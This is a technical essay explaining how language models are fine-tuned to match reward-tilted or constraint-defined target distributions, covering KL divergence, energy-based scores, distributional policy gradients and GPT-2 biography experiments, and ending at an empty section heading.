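# Fine-tuning language models to match a reward-tilted target distribution

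## What it means to match a target distribution

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, avoid certain content or solve problems more reliably. Much fine-tuning uses a reward, which is a score that a program or a second model gives each output, and training raises the probability of outputs that score well. In distribution matching, developers first write a formula for how probable each output should be, usually the original model's probabilities reweighted by the reward, and then train the model to reproduce that distribution.

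The two approaches differ because a reward specifies how good an output is but not how often the model should produce it. A theorem may have several valid proofs, and a model that always gives the same one still receives the maximum reward.

### The probability of a whole text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model produces them one at a time, from left to right. At each step a neural network takes the tokens so far and computes one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which turns them into probabilities. The probability of a whole text y = (y₁, …, yₙ) is the product of the probabilities at the separate steps:

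π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · … · π(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A text of three tokens with step probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. If there is a prompt, it comes before y₁ and every step probability is conditioned on it, but formulas commonly omit it.

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to factor a joint distribution. The autoregressive form is convenient because the probabilities sum to 1 at every step. As Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) explain in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, this means that the probabilities of all whole texts also sum to 1, anyone can compute the probability of a given text, and a series of small random choices produces an exact sample. Distributions over texts defined by another formula can lack all three properties, and most target distributions do.

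### Rewards, verifiers and REINFORCE

A reward r(y) assigns a number to a complete output y. It may come from a model of human preferences or from an ordinary program. The simplest kind is a verifier v(y), which returns 1 for an acceptable output and 0 otherwise. For generated code, the verifier can be a set of unit tests. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs mechanically.

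Reinforcement learning treats the model in training as a policy, π_θ, with parameters θ, and tries to maximize its expected reward J(θ), the average of r(y) over the policy's own outputs. The awkward part is that θ affects J only by changing which texts come up, and one cannot differentiate through a random draw. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this with an identity. Write the expectation as a sum over texts, differentiate, and replace ∇π_θ by π_θ·∇log π_θ, which is the same thing:

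∇J = Σ r(y)·∇π_θ(y) = Σ π_θ(y)·r(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = E[r(y)·∇log π_θ(y)]

The last expression is an average over outputs of the policy, so we can estimate it from a batch of samples. The training program draws texts and scores them. For each text, it moves θ in the direction that raises the text's log-probability, by an amount proportional to the reward. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable, so any checker that returns a number can provide it.

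### Four answers

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and only A is wrong. The base model π₀, the model before this fine-tuning, gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The natural target gives A zero probability and keeps B, C and D in their original proportions.

| Answer | Base model π₀ | Verifier v | Score P = π₀·v | Target p = P/Z | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
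| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Three terms in the table recur throughout the literature. The target distribution p is the explicitly defined distribution that the policy should match. The unnormalized score P is a non-negative function, computable for any output, that is proportional to p. It is also called an energy-based model because physicists usually write P as exp(−energy). The partition function Z is the sum of P over all outputs. With a yes/no filter on the base model, Z is the base model's pass rate, here one half. For graded rewards, the usual score is P(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), which gives the reward-tilted distribution. A smaller temperature β makes the tilt stronger.

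A policy that reproduces p earns an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that always answers B. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that if a single output has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on that output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and exploration is flawless. With a verifier, however, every right answer gets the same maximum reward, so any mixture of B, C and D is optimal, including p. Maximizing reward then doesn't force the policy to collapse onto one answer, but it doesn't favour p over the other mixtures either.

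REINFORCE breaks the tie in favor of B in a simple case where the policy has one logit per answer and starts at the base model. The exact gradient for an answer's logit is π_θ(answer)·(reward − J), which is −0.25 for A, +0.15 for B, +0.075 for C and +0.025 for D. A right answer's logit rises in proportion to the answer's current probability, so B, which starts at twice the probability of C, has about 2.16 times C's probability after one step of size 1. The lead keeps growing, and in the limit of exact gradients and small steps the policy very slowly converges to B alone. A real network shares its parameters among all outputs and learns from noisy samples, so this is only a sketch of a mechanism.

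Entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can distinguish the policies where reward cannot. Entropy, −Σ π(y)·log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is, in nats if the logarithm is natural. KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/p(y)), measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, and its value depends on their order. Forward KL, KL(p‖π_θ), puts the target first and is large when the policy misses outputs that the target includes. Reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖p), is large when the policy produces outputs that the target excludes.

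| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | KL from the base model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.69 | ∞ |
| Target p | 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | ∞ | 0.51 |

The target's divergence from the base model is log 2, or 0.69 nats, because every surviving answer has doubled in probability. No policy that avoids A can have a smaller one. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, made this closeness the defining requirement of their targets. The policy that always answers B sits at 1.20 nats, so it has moved much further than the task required. Its forward KL is infinite since it never produces C or D, while its reverse KL is a modest 0.51. (A common remedy for collapse subtracts a penalty for KL from the base model, and this turns out to be reverse-KL matching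 of the reward-tilted distribution.)

The value of the spread in C and D depends on how the model is used. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarization a user may care only about the single best output. But they argue that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw on the whole distribution can improve on it. The case for spread is more direct in theorem proving. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that some hard theorems may be provable only by rare derivations, and a model that repeats one style of proof gains little from a second attempt. Someone who takes one answer per question and trusts the verifier completely loses nothing by using B.

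Some aims cannot be expressed as a reward on single outputs. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that should mention women in half of its texts. Because this condition is about the proportion of texts, no individual text can satisfy or violate it.

### Easy to score, hard to sample

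Computing P(y) for one text takes little compute. One run of the base model over the text gives π₀(y), one call to the verifier gives v(y), and their product is the score P(y). The ratio of two texts' scores equals the ratio of their probabilities under the target, so we can tell that B is twice as probable as C without knowing Z. Computing p(y) itself requires Z, which is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 100 tokens, that sum has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms.

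The main obstacle is drawing samples from p, since Z can be estimated by sampling. Khalifa and colleagues observe that knowing Z would still not let us sample from p. The formula for p gives the probability of a text we already have, but it is little help in finding such texts.

The obvious idea is to generate from p token by token, as one does with the base model. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show exactly what this would take. The target's probability for the next token is the base model's probability multiplied by a correction:

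p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = π₀(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · ψ(y₁ … yₜ) / ψ(y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For a verifier, ψ of a prefix is the probability that the base model, continuing from that prefix, produces an acceptable text. Suppose each of the four answers is two tokens long, A and C share a first token, and B and D share another. The base model starts with the A/C token 65% of the time. Only 0.15/0.65, or 23%, of the continuations from there are right, whereas every continuation of the B/D token is right. The target therefore starts with the A/C token only 0.65 × 0.23/0.5 = 30% of the time, and with the B/D token 70% of the time, so even the first token's probability depends on all the possible continuations. The sum that gives ψ is short for four answers, but for long texts it runs over all continuations, is as intractable as Z, and must be computed for every candidate token at every step.

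Sampling from the filtered target is hard but possible. One can draw from the base model and discard every answer that fails the verifier. The remaining answers are exact samples from the filtered target. Each one takes 1/Z draws on average, which is two draws in the four-answer example and a million when the base model passes one time in a million.

Importance sampling offers a partial way out: it estimates averages under p without any samples from p. One draws from a proposal q, a distribution that is easy to sample, and weights each draw by how much more probable it is under the target:

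E over p of f(y) = E over q of (p(y)/q(y))·f(y)

With P in place of p, the weights are P(y)/q(y), and their average estimates Z. Dividing the weighted sum of f by the sum of the weights estimates the expectation of f without requiring Z. Parshakova and colleagues use this self-normalized estimate and note that it is biased for any finite number of samples but converges to the true value as the number grows.

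The reliability of the estimate depends on the proposal q. If q is the base model, the weights in the example are the verifier's zeros and ones, which average 0.5, the value of Z. If q is the target itself, every weight equals 0.5 exactly. If q is the policy that always answers B, every weight equals 0.3, so the estimate of Z never varies but is wrong. The method requires q to give some probability to every answer that p can produce, and this policy never produces C or D. Giving them a very small probability can still lead to a poor estimate. A proposal of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on B, C and D gives weights of about 0.31, 15 and 5. The average is right in the long run, but a batch of twenty samples will usually contain only Bs and give an estimate of 0.31. Any training method that samples only from the policy risks the same problem, because once the policy stops producing C, the samples will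 contain no evidence that it is missing.

### Define the target, then approximate it

Distribution matching thus consists of two steps that differ greatly in difficulty. The first is to write down P. The second is to train an autoregressive policy whose samples follow p, so that one can again sample from left to right. Korbak and colleagues see this separation as the main benefit of the Bayesian view, since it lets one distinguish a target that does not capture what people want from a policy that does not match its target. If a fine-tuned model never answers D, one can check whether D was in the target, which is not possible under plain reward maximization.

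The idea in this form dates from 2019. Parshakova and colleagues worked with artificial strings of zeros and ones that had to contain a fixed pattern. They fitted an unnormalized score to the data, drew samples from it by rejection, and trained a second autoregressive model on those samples. This works only where rejection sampling is practical. Later that year, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) removed this restriction in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, using a method related to REINFORCE that needs no samples from the target. They also warned against treating P as a reward and maximizing it, which tends to concentrate the probability on a few sequences. In the example with four answers, always answering B gives an average P of 0.30, while the target itself averages only 0.23, so maximizing P would favor always answering B over matching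 the target.

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. They could define a target distribution in which every text had a given property, such as a topic, or in which a given proportion of texts did.

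## Writing down the target distribution

The base model gives every text a probability, so developers can specify a target distribution by stating how much each text's probability should rise or fall. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three forms of target, based on the kind of preference people want to impose.

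| What people want | Score P(y) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every output passes a check | π₀(y)·v(y) | No text contains a curse word |
| Better outputs become more common | π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) | Answers are more helpful |
| A property has a chosen average over all outputs | π₀(y)·exp(Σλᵢφᵢ(y)) | Half of biographies are about women |

In each case, the score is the base model's probability times a non-negative factor. Two texts with the same factor keep their relative probabilities from the base model, so the target retains the base model's grammar, knowledge and style.

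### Filters and tilts

A filter suits pass-or-fail requirements, such as whether a proof is correct. Helpfulness is a matter of degree, so people usually express it as a graded reward and use the tilt. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where r models human preferences, and to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where r is a verifier.

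In the four-answer example, the right answers B, C and D have reward 1 and A has reward 0. The tilt multiplies the scores of B, C and D by exp(1/β), which is 2.72 at β = 1, and leaves A's score at 0.5. The scores sum to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.86, so A has probability 0.5/1.86 = 0.27. At β = 0.2, the factor is 148 and A's probability falls to 0.007.

| Answer | Base model | Tilt, β = 1 | Tilt, β = 0.5 | Tilt, β = 0.2 | Filter |
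|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.596 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.298 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.10 |

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that with a verifier as the reward, the tilt converges to the filter as β goes to 0. At any β above 0, A still has some probability, so a policy that matched the tilt perfectly would still sometimes give wrong answers.

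The share of correct answers under the tilted target depends on the prompt. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) shows that with a yes/no reward, the tilt adds a constant to the log-odds of success. That paper's β multiplies the reward; in the notation used here, the constant is 1/β. At β = 0.2, the odds of success rise about 148-fold. The target's success rate is then about 99% on a question that the base model gets right half the time, but only about 148 in a million on a problem that it solves once in a million attempts. Filtering for correct answers would give 100% in both cases. A developer who uses one β for a whole training set therefore sets a weak target for the hardest problems, perhaps without noticing.

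With graded rewards, a small β concentrates the tilt on whatever scores highest, even if the runner-up is nearly as good. This is one reason common targets can themselves be narrow. Go and colleagues used the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text is positive as the reward, with β = 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 raises that probability to the tenth power, so a text rated 90% positive gets a factor about 357 times that of a text rated 50%. At β = 1 the ratio would be 1.8.

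The tilt is not an arbitrary choice of formula. It follows from the KL penalty mentioned earlier, because for any distribution q the penalized reward splits into two terms:

E over q of r(y) − β·KL(q‖π₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖p)

Here p is the tilt. Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero only when q = p, so the tilt is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains this proof. If r is the base model's own log-probability, the optimum is a power distribution, π₀ raised to a power and renormalized. At β = 1 the objective is 0.62 for the tilt, 0.50 for the base model, 0.31 for the filter and −0.20 for always answering B. The filter does worse than no fine-tuning because it gains half a point of reward but adds 0.69 nats of divergence. At β = 0.2 the filter and the tilt score almost the same, 0.861 and 0.863.

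Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This interpretation is literal when exp(r/β) is a likelihood, such as the probability of an observed answer given some hidden text that led to it, and looser when r is a preference score. Bayes' rule does not determine β, so someone has to choose how much weight to give the evidence.

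### Fixing an average

A requirement that half of all biographies be about women needs another kind of specification. Khalifa and colleagues define features, φ₁ to φₖ, each of which assigns a number to a text, and then specify each feature's average over the target distribution. For example, setting the average of a yes/no sports feature to 1 and that of a female-character feature to 0.5 requires every text to be about sports and half of them to mention a female character. Features can also be graded. Go and colleagues scored how respectfully GPT-2 continued prompts about religious groups. The average score was 0.385 for prompts about Muslims and 0.568 for prompts about Christians, so they set 0.568 as the required average for prompts about Muslims.

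Suppose A, B, C and D are now four biographies, with A and B about men and C and D about women. The base model writes about women 20% of the time. To raise this to 50%, we multiply the scores of C and D by 4 (λ = log 4 ≈ 1.39), then divide all four scores by their new sum, 1.6. The target probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.125. C is still three times as probable as D.

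Plenty of other distributions also meet the requirement. One could produce A half the time and D the other half. Khalifa and colleagues therefore ask for the distribution c that meets the constraints with the smallest KL(c‖π₀), and they take the answer from *Information Theory and Statistics* by Csiszár and Shields (2004). Assume a finite set of texts, a base model that gives each of them some probability, and constraints that at least one distribution can meet. Then exactly one distribution is closest to the base model, and its score is

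P(y) = π₀(y) · 1[y ∈ S] · exp(Σλᵢφᵢ(y))

where S contains every text that at least one qualifying distribution can produce, and 1[y ∈ S] is 1 for those texts and 0 for the rest. The filter is a special case. If every text must pass a check, S is the set of passing texts, and they all have the same feature value. The exponential is then the same constant for all of them and cancels, which leaves π₀·v. If the base model is uniform, minimizing KL amounts to maximizing entropy, which is the principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957.

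The reason there is only one such distribution is a relation called the Pythagorean identity. For every distribution c that meets the constraints,

KL(c‖π₀) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖π₀)

Csiszár and Shields treat KL divergence as an analogue of squared distance. The base model, the target p and any other distribution c that meets the constraints then form a right triangle with the right angle at p. The side from c to the base model is the longest, so no distribution that meets the constraints can be closer to the base model than p. In the original question-answering version of the example, the policy that always answers B is 1.20 nats from the base model, the sum of its 0.51 nats from the filtered target and the target's 0.69 nats from the base model. For the half-A, half-D distribution, the sum is 0.93 + 0.22 = 1.15 nats.

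*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the identity without calculus for the case where finite λ's satisfy the constraints. In that case, log(p(y)/π₀(y)) equals λ·φ(y) − log Z, which depends on the text only through its features. Since c and p have the same feature averages, this log-ratio has the same average under both, and its average under p is KL(p‖π₀). Adding KL(c‖p) gives KL(c‖π₀). Because KL(c‖p) is zero only when c = p, any other c that satisfies the constraints has a larger KL divergence from π₀ than p does.

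The identity also lets developers add constraints later. For example, the verifier removes A, and the filtered target then gives C and D a combined probability of 0.40. If a developer wants them to come up half the time, multiplying their scores by 1.5 and renormalizing gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. This new target is 0.02 nats from the filtered target and 0.71 from the base model. Khalifa and colleagues prove that adding a constraint to the old target always gives the same distribution as starting again from the base model with all the constraints.

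An average at the limit of what is possible is harder to express. For example, no finite λ makes 100% of texts pass a check, because the exponential never reaches zero. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) excludes such cases with a condition on the requested average, which guarantees that a solution exists and is an exponential tilt. Khalifa and colleagues allow these cases and approximate the solution with a large λ, much as a tilt with a small β approximates the filter.

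### Finding λ

People choose the feature averages they want, then solve for the λ's that produce them. For a single yes/no feature, exp(λ) is the desired odds divided by the base model's odds. If the base model writes about women 7.4% of the time, reaching 50% requires exp(λ) ≈ 12.5, so λ ≈ 2.5. Several overlapping features require a search, because raising the share of artists also changes the share of women.

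Khalifa and colleagues first draw N texts from the base model and compute their features. With the base model as the proposal, each text's importance weight is exp(λ·φ(y)), and the self-normalized averages

μ̂(λ) = Σ exp(λ·φ(yⱼ))·φ(yⱼ) / Σ exp(λ·φ(yⱼ))

estimate what the feature averages would be under the target with those λ's. The program then adjusts λ by gradient descent on the squared difference between μ̂(λ) and the desired values. It can use the same texts throughout, since a change in λ only changes their weights, so this step is cheap next to training a policy. Dymetman's results also explain why the search is well behaved, at least for one feature. The slope of log Z in λ is the feature's average, and log Z is convex, so the average never falls as λ rises.

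The estimate can still be inaccurate, especially for rare combinations of features. Khalifa and colleagues used 20,000 texts and stopped once the total squared error fell below 0.01. This permits an error of up to 0.1 on a single feature, so a target meant to contain 50% women might contain only 40%. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) reports that only 0.14% of the base model's biographies in this setting were about female scientists. At that rate, a batch of 20,000 contains about 28 of them, and the estimate of how the gender and science features interact depends on these few texts.

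### The biography experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had further trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They classified a text as female by the share of its pronouns that were female, and detected professions with word lists. After fitting λ, they trained a policy on the resulting target.

| Experiment | Property | Desired | Before | After |
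|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender alone | Female | 50% | 7.4% | about 36% |
| Four professions at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Sports only, half female | Female | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Art only, half female | Female | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
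| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Business and politics only, half female | Female | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Science only, half female | Female | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every average moved toward its desired value, including those that had to fall. The business share barely changed when it was already about right. But no experiment raised the share of women above 38%, and science, the rarest profession at the start, ended furthest below its desired share. These results from 2020 used a very small model, and they matter now mainly because they show that one formula can handle proportions and strict requirements together.

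The shortfall could come from inaccurate λ's in the target or from a policy that failed to match the target. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models* repeats the science experiment, but draws approximate samples from the target itself using a form of rejection sampling. With about one proposal in a thousand accepted, 99.8% of the samples were about scientists and 49.5% were about women, compared with 69.0% and 27.3% for the trained policy. So a target of this form can produce the requested proportions almost exactly, and nearly all of the error in that replication came from the policy. The loose stopping rule may have caused some of the error in the original experiments, but probably not most of it.

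Khalifa and colleagues found the same difficulty even when there was no doubt about the target. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", which are exact samples from the filtered target. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of these by ordinary supervised learning, holding out 500 for validation. At the lowest validation loss, only 56% of the model's outputs contained the word. Further training raised the figure, but the model then began to overfit. A larger training set might have helped, but it is hard to blame the reward or the λ's, because the experiment used neither. The training objective also matters. Go and colleagues repeated the task of balancing gender among scientists and came closer to the target by minimizing divergences other than forward KL.

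### What the target cannot repair

A policy can match its target perfectly and still be bad, because the target includes any mistakes in the reward. If the verifier in the four-answer example wrongly accepts A and rejects D, the filtered target gives A a probability of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. A perfectly trained policy is then wrong slightly more often than the base model.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives an exact formula for the loss from tilting with a wrong reward. The loss, measured by the true reward minus the KL penalty, is β times the KL divergence of the wrong target from the right one. With the faulty verifier, the loss is 0.15 at β = 1 and 0.40 at β = 0.2, so in this example the same error causes a larger loss when the tilt is stronger. In both cases, the model that matches the wrong target scores below the 0.50 that the base model gets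 without fine-tuning.

Mistakes also spread to properties that nobody asked to change. The general formula, included in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), is that as the tilt grows stronger, the average of any other quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. If a preference model tends to score longer answers higher, tilting by it makes answers longer, even if the extra length doesn't improve them.

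In the biography experiments, one feature only roughly captures what people meant. Its word list for business and politics includes "journalist", "queen" and "king". One published sample describes an American actress, singer and beauty pageant contestant, but counts as business and politics because it later mentions journalism. The target's average may be exactly right by the word list and still differ from a reader's count.

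The target also inherits the base model's gaps. If the base model never solves a problem, tilting leaves the distribution unchanged, as *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* notes, and the filtered target is undefined because Z = 0. A softmax model gives every text some probability, so an exact zero is unusual, but a solution with probability 10⁻¹² is in practice too rare to find by sampling.

A constraint on one property doesn't change the proportions within each group. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models*, the base model wrote about women 7.5% of the time and about female scientists 0.14% of the time, so about 1.9% of its texts about women were about scientists. A target that only balances gender would leave that 1.9% unchanged. Minimizing KL from the base model preserves its biases as well as its desirable behavior, so constraints can remove only the biases that someone has identified.

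Defenders of explicit targets can reply that all fine-tuning depends on its reward, and that writing the target down at least lets people inspect the choice before training. For example, they can use weighted samples from the base model to estimate the average length of the target's outputs or the share that are about women, and notice if that share is 40% when they had asked for 50%.

I think this reply is right but modest.

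Inspecting the target covers only the properties that someone thinks to check, and a learned preference model remains opaque even when its score appears explicitly in the formula. Inspection is also possible for methods that don't start from a target. The target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which Go and colleagues describe as implicit, is the reward-tilted distribution, so anyone who knows the reward, β and the base model can examine it in the same way.

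## Learning the target with distributional policy gradients

Parshakova and colleagues introduced distributional policy gradients (DPG) in 2019 to train a policy without samples from the target. DPG lowers the forward KL, KL(p‖π_θ), and its update differs from the REINFORCE update in a single factor.

### From the forward KL to an update

The forward KL splits into two sums:

KL(p‖π_θ) = Σ p(y)·log p(y) − Σ p(y)·log π_θ(y)

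Only the second sum contains θ, so the direction that lowers the divergence is

−∇KL(p‖π_θ) = Σ p(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = E over p of ∇log π_θ(y)

This is ordinary supervised learning: draw texts from p and raise their log-probability. But we have no texts from p. Importance sampling gets around this. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_θ(y) turns the same sum into an average over the policy's own texts:

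Σ π_θ(y)·(p(y)/π_θ(y))·∇log π_θ(y) = E over π_θ of (p(y)/π_θ(y))·∇log π_θ(y)

The training program can compute P(y) and π_θ(y) for any text it has generated. Z is unknown, but p/π_θ is P/π_θ divided by Z. Because Z is the same for every text, leaving it out only rescales the gradient, and the learning rate can compensate for that.

Subtracting 1 from the ratio p/π_θ leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the expectation of ∇log π_θ under π_θ equals the gradient of Σπ_θ(y), which is zero since the sum is always 1. Kruszewski and colleagues write the gradient this way, with p/π_θ − 1 as a pseudo-reward. It is positive for texts the policy produces too rarely, negative for texts it produces too often, and zero where the policy matches the target.

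### One update with four answers

At the start of training, the policy is the base model. In the four-answer example, p/π_θ is 2 for B, C and D and 0 for A, so the pseudo-reward, p/π_θ − 1, is +1 for the right answers and −1 for A. REINFORCE with the mean reward subtracted gives +0.5 and −0.5, so the two updates point in the same direction and DPG's is twice as large. The directions match for any filter v, because p/π₀ = v/Z and the pseudo-reward is therefore (v − Z)/Z, which is REINFORCE's v − Z scaled by 1/Z.

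The methods part ways once the policy has moved. Suppose it has reached 0.1, 0.8, 0.08 and 0.02. With one logit per answer, the two methods give these expected updates for a step of size 1:

| Answer | Target p | Policy π_θ | p/π_θ − 1 | DPG: change in logit | Reward − mean | REINFORCE: change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.9 | −0.090 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.1 | +0.080 |
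| C | 0.30 | 0.08 | +2.75 | +0.22 | +0.1 | +0.008 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 | +4 | +0.08 | +0.1 | +0.002 |

REINFORCE still raises the probability of B, because B is right and the policy produces it often. DPG lowers it, because the policy's probability for B is 0.8 and the target's is only 0.6. After the step, B is at 0.82 and C at 0.076 with REINFORCE, compared with 0.76 and 0.115 with DPG.

A small drawback of DPG's step is that it raises A's probability from 0.100 to 0.104, because A's logit falls by less than B's and some of the probability that B loses goes to A. REINFORCE lowers A's probability to 0.086. Later DPG steps do remove A, but the forward KL puts more weight on finding C and D than on removing A quickly.

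### Why the pseudo-reward is not a reward to maximize

Since P/π_θ stands exactly where REINFORCE has r, it is tempting to say that DPG maximizes the average of P/π_θ. Korbak and colleagues show that it does not. When a reward R depends on θ, the gradient of its average has two terms:

∇E[R] = E[R·∇log π_θ] + E[∇R]

An ordinary reward does not change with θ, so the second term is zero. For R = P/π_θ the second term is not zero, but DPG still uses only the first. Because ∇(P/π_θ) = −(P/π_θ)·∇log π_θ, the second term exactly cancels the first. They cancel because the average of P/π_θ over the policy is ΣP(y) = Z for any policy that covers the target, which leaves nothing to maximize. For example, both policies above have an average of 0.5.

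For the same reason, a developer can't track progress by plotting the average pseudo-reward. The average of |p/π_θ − 1| is more useful. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities under p and π_θ, which is twice the total variation distance. In the example, this average falls from 1 at the start to 0.6 at the second policy.

With a KL penalty, the reward R = r − β·log(π_θ/π₀) also depends on θ, but its gradient, −β·∇log π_θ, averages to zero over samples from π_θ. Standard reinforcement learning code therefore computes the right gradient without any correction.

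### Noise and the baseline

DPG's gradient estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off. For example, D has the largest pseudo-reward in the table, +4, but makes up only 2% of the policy's answers, so about two-thirds of 20-answer batches contain no D. The further the policy's probability for an answer falls below the target's, the larger that answer's weight and the less often it is sampled.

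Subtracting a constant, called a baseline in reinforcement learning, reduces this noise. The baseline is usually the mean reward. For DPG, the mean of P/π_θ is Z, so subtracting the baseline gives P/π_θ − Z, which is Z times the pseudo-reward above. Without the baseline, all the weights are zero or positive, so each sampled B raises B's probability, which falls overall only because the rarer Cs and Ds have larger weights. With the baseline, each sampled B lowers B's probability directly. At the second policy, the baseline cuts the variance of a single sample's gradient, summed over the four logits, from 2.41 to 1.47 when the weights are in units of p/π_θ.

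The baseline matters most near the end of training. When the policy equals the target, every weight without a baseline is 1, so each sample still moves the logits at random, with a variance of 0.54. With the baseline, every weight is 0, so the samples don't move the policy.

Z also has a practical advantage over the mean reward because it depends only on P, so a program can average its estimates of Z over the whole run. The program must estimate the mean reward again after each update, since it changes whenever the policy does. Korbak and colleagues note that Z is not the best possible constant. The optimal constant weights each text's reward by the squared size of its gradient, but practitioners rarely use it.

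A blunter remedy is to cap the weights, as Kruszewski and colleagues do when training theorem provers with a family of divergences that includes the forward KL. A cap of 2 would lower the pseudo-rewards of C and D in the table from 2.75 and 4 to 2. The target is still a fixed point, since every pseudo-reward there is zero, but the policy recovers its rarest answers more slowly.

### Sampling from a proposal

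The texts need not come from the policy. For any proposal q that covers the target, the same trick gives

−∇KL(p‖π_θ) = E over q of (p(y)/q(y))·∇log π_θ(y)

The baseline must now correct for the change of sampler, so it becomes Z·π_θ(y)/q(y). With the base model as q and the same lopsided policy as above, the weights p/q − π_θ/q are −0.2 for A, −0.67 for B, +1.47 for C and +1.6 for D. C and D make up 20% of the samples instead of 10% and have smaller weights, so the variance falls again, from 1.47 to 0.62.

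A fixed proposal wastes effort when the base model seldom produces anything acceptable. Khalifa and colleagues therefore use KL-adaptive DPG:

1. Start with q and π_θ both equal to the base model.
2. Draw a batch from q and update θ with the weights P/q.
3. Estimate KL(p‖π_θ) and KL(p‖q) from the same texts.
4. Replace q by the current policy only if the policy's divergence is smaller, then return to step 2.

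The third step needs no samples from p either, because

KL(p‖π_θ) = −log Z + (1/Z)·E over q of (P(y)/q(y))·log(P(y)/π_θ(y))

The program estimates Z as the average of P/q in each batch and keeps a running mean of these estimates. Parshakova and colleagues instead compared the two models' likelihoods on a validation set, but no validation set is available when the only starting point is a formula.

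The test guards against adopting a collapsed policy. If the policy almost never produces C, a batch from the old q will still contain some Cs, and log(P/π_θ) will be large for them. But the KL divergence is only a rough guide to how good a proposal is. In the example it is 0.69 for the base model and 0.38 for the lopsided policy, so the rule would switch to the policy, even though the base model gives the less noisy gradient. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that no measure is obviously best, and also tried total variation distance.

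Their ablation compared both versions with one whose proposal never changes. The task was to make GPT-2 include a given word: "US", which occurs in about 1 in 100 of its texts, "Paris", in about 1 in 1,000, or "Vampire", in about 1 in 10,000. Each variant ran for 10,000 updates with three random seeds. The two adaptive versions converged at similar rates, both much faster than the fixed-proposal version, and their lead was larger for rarer words. My toy example is misleading here because its base model, which is right half the time, is already a good proposal.

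### Testing the baseline

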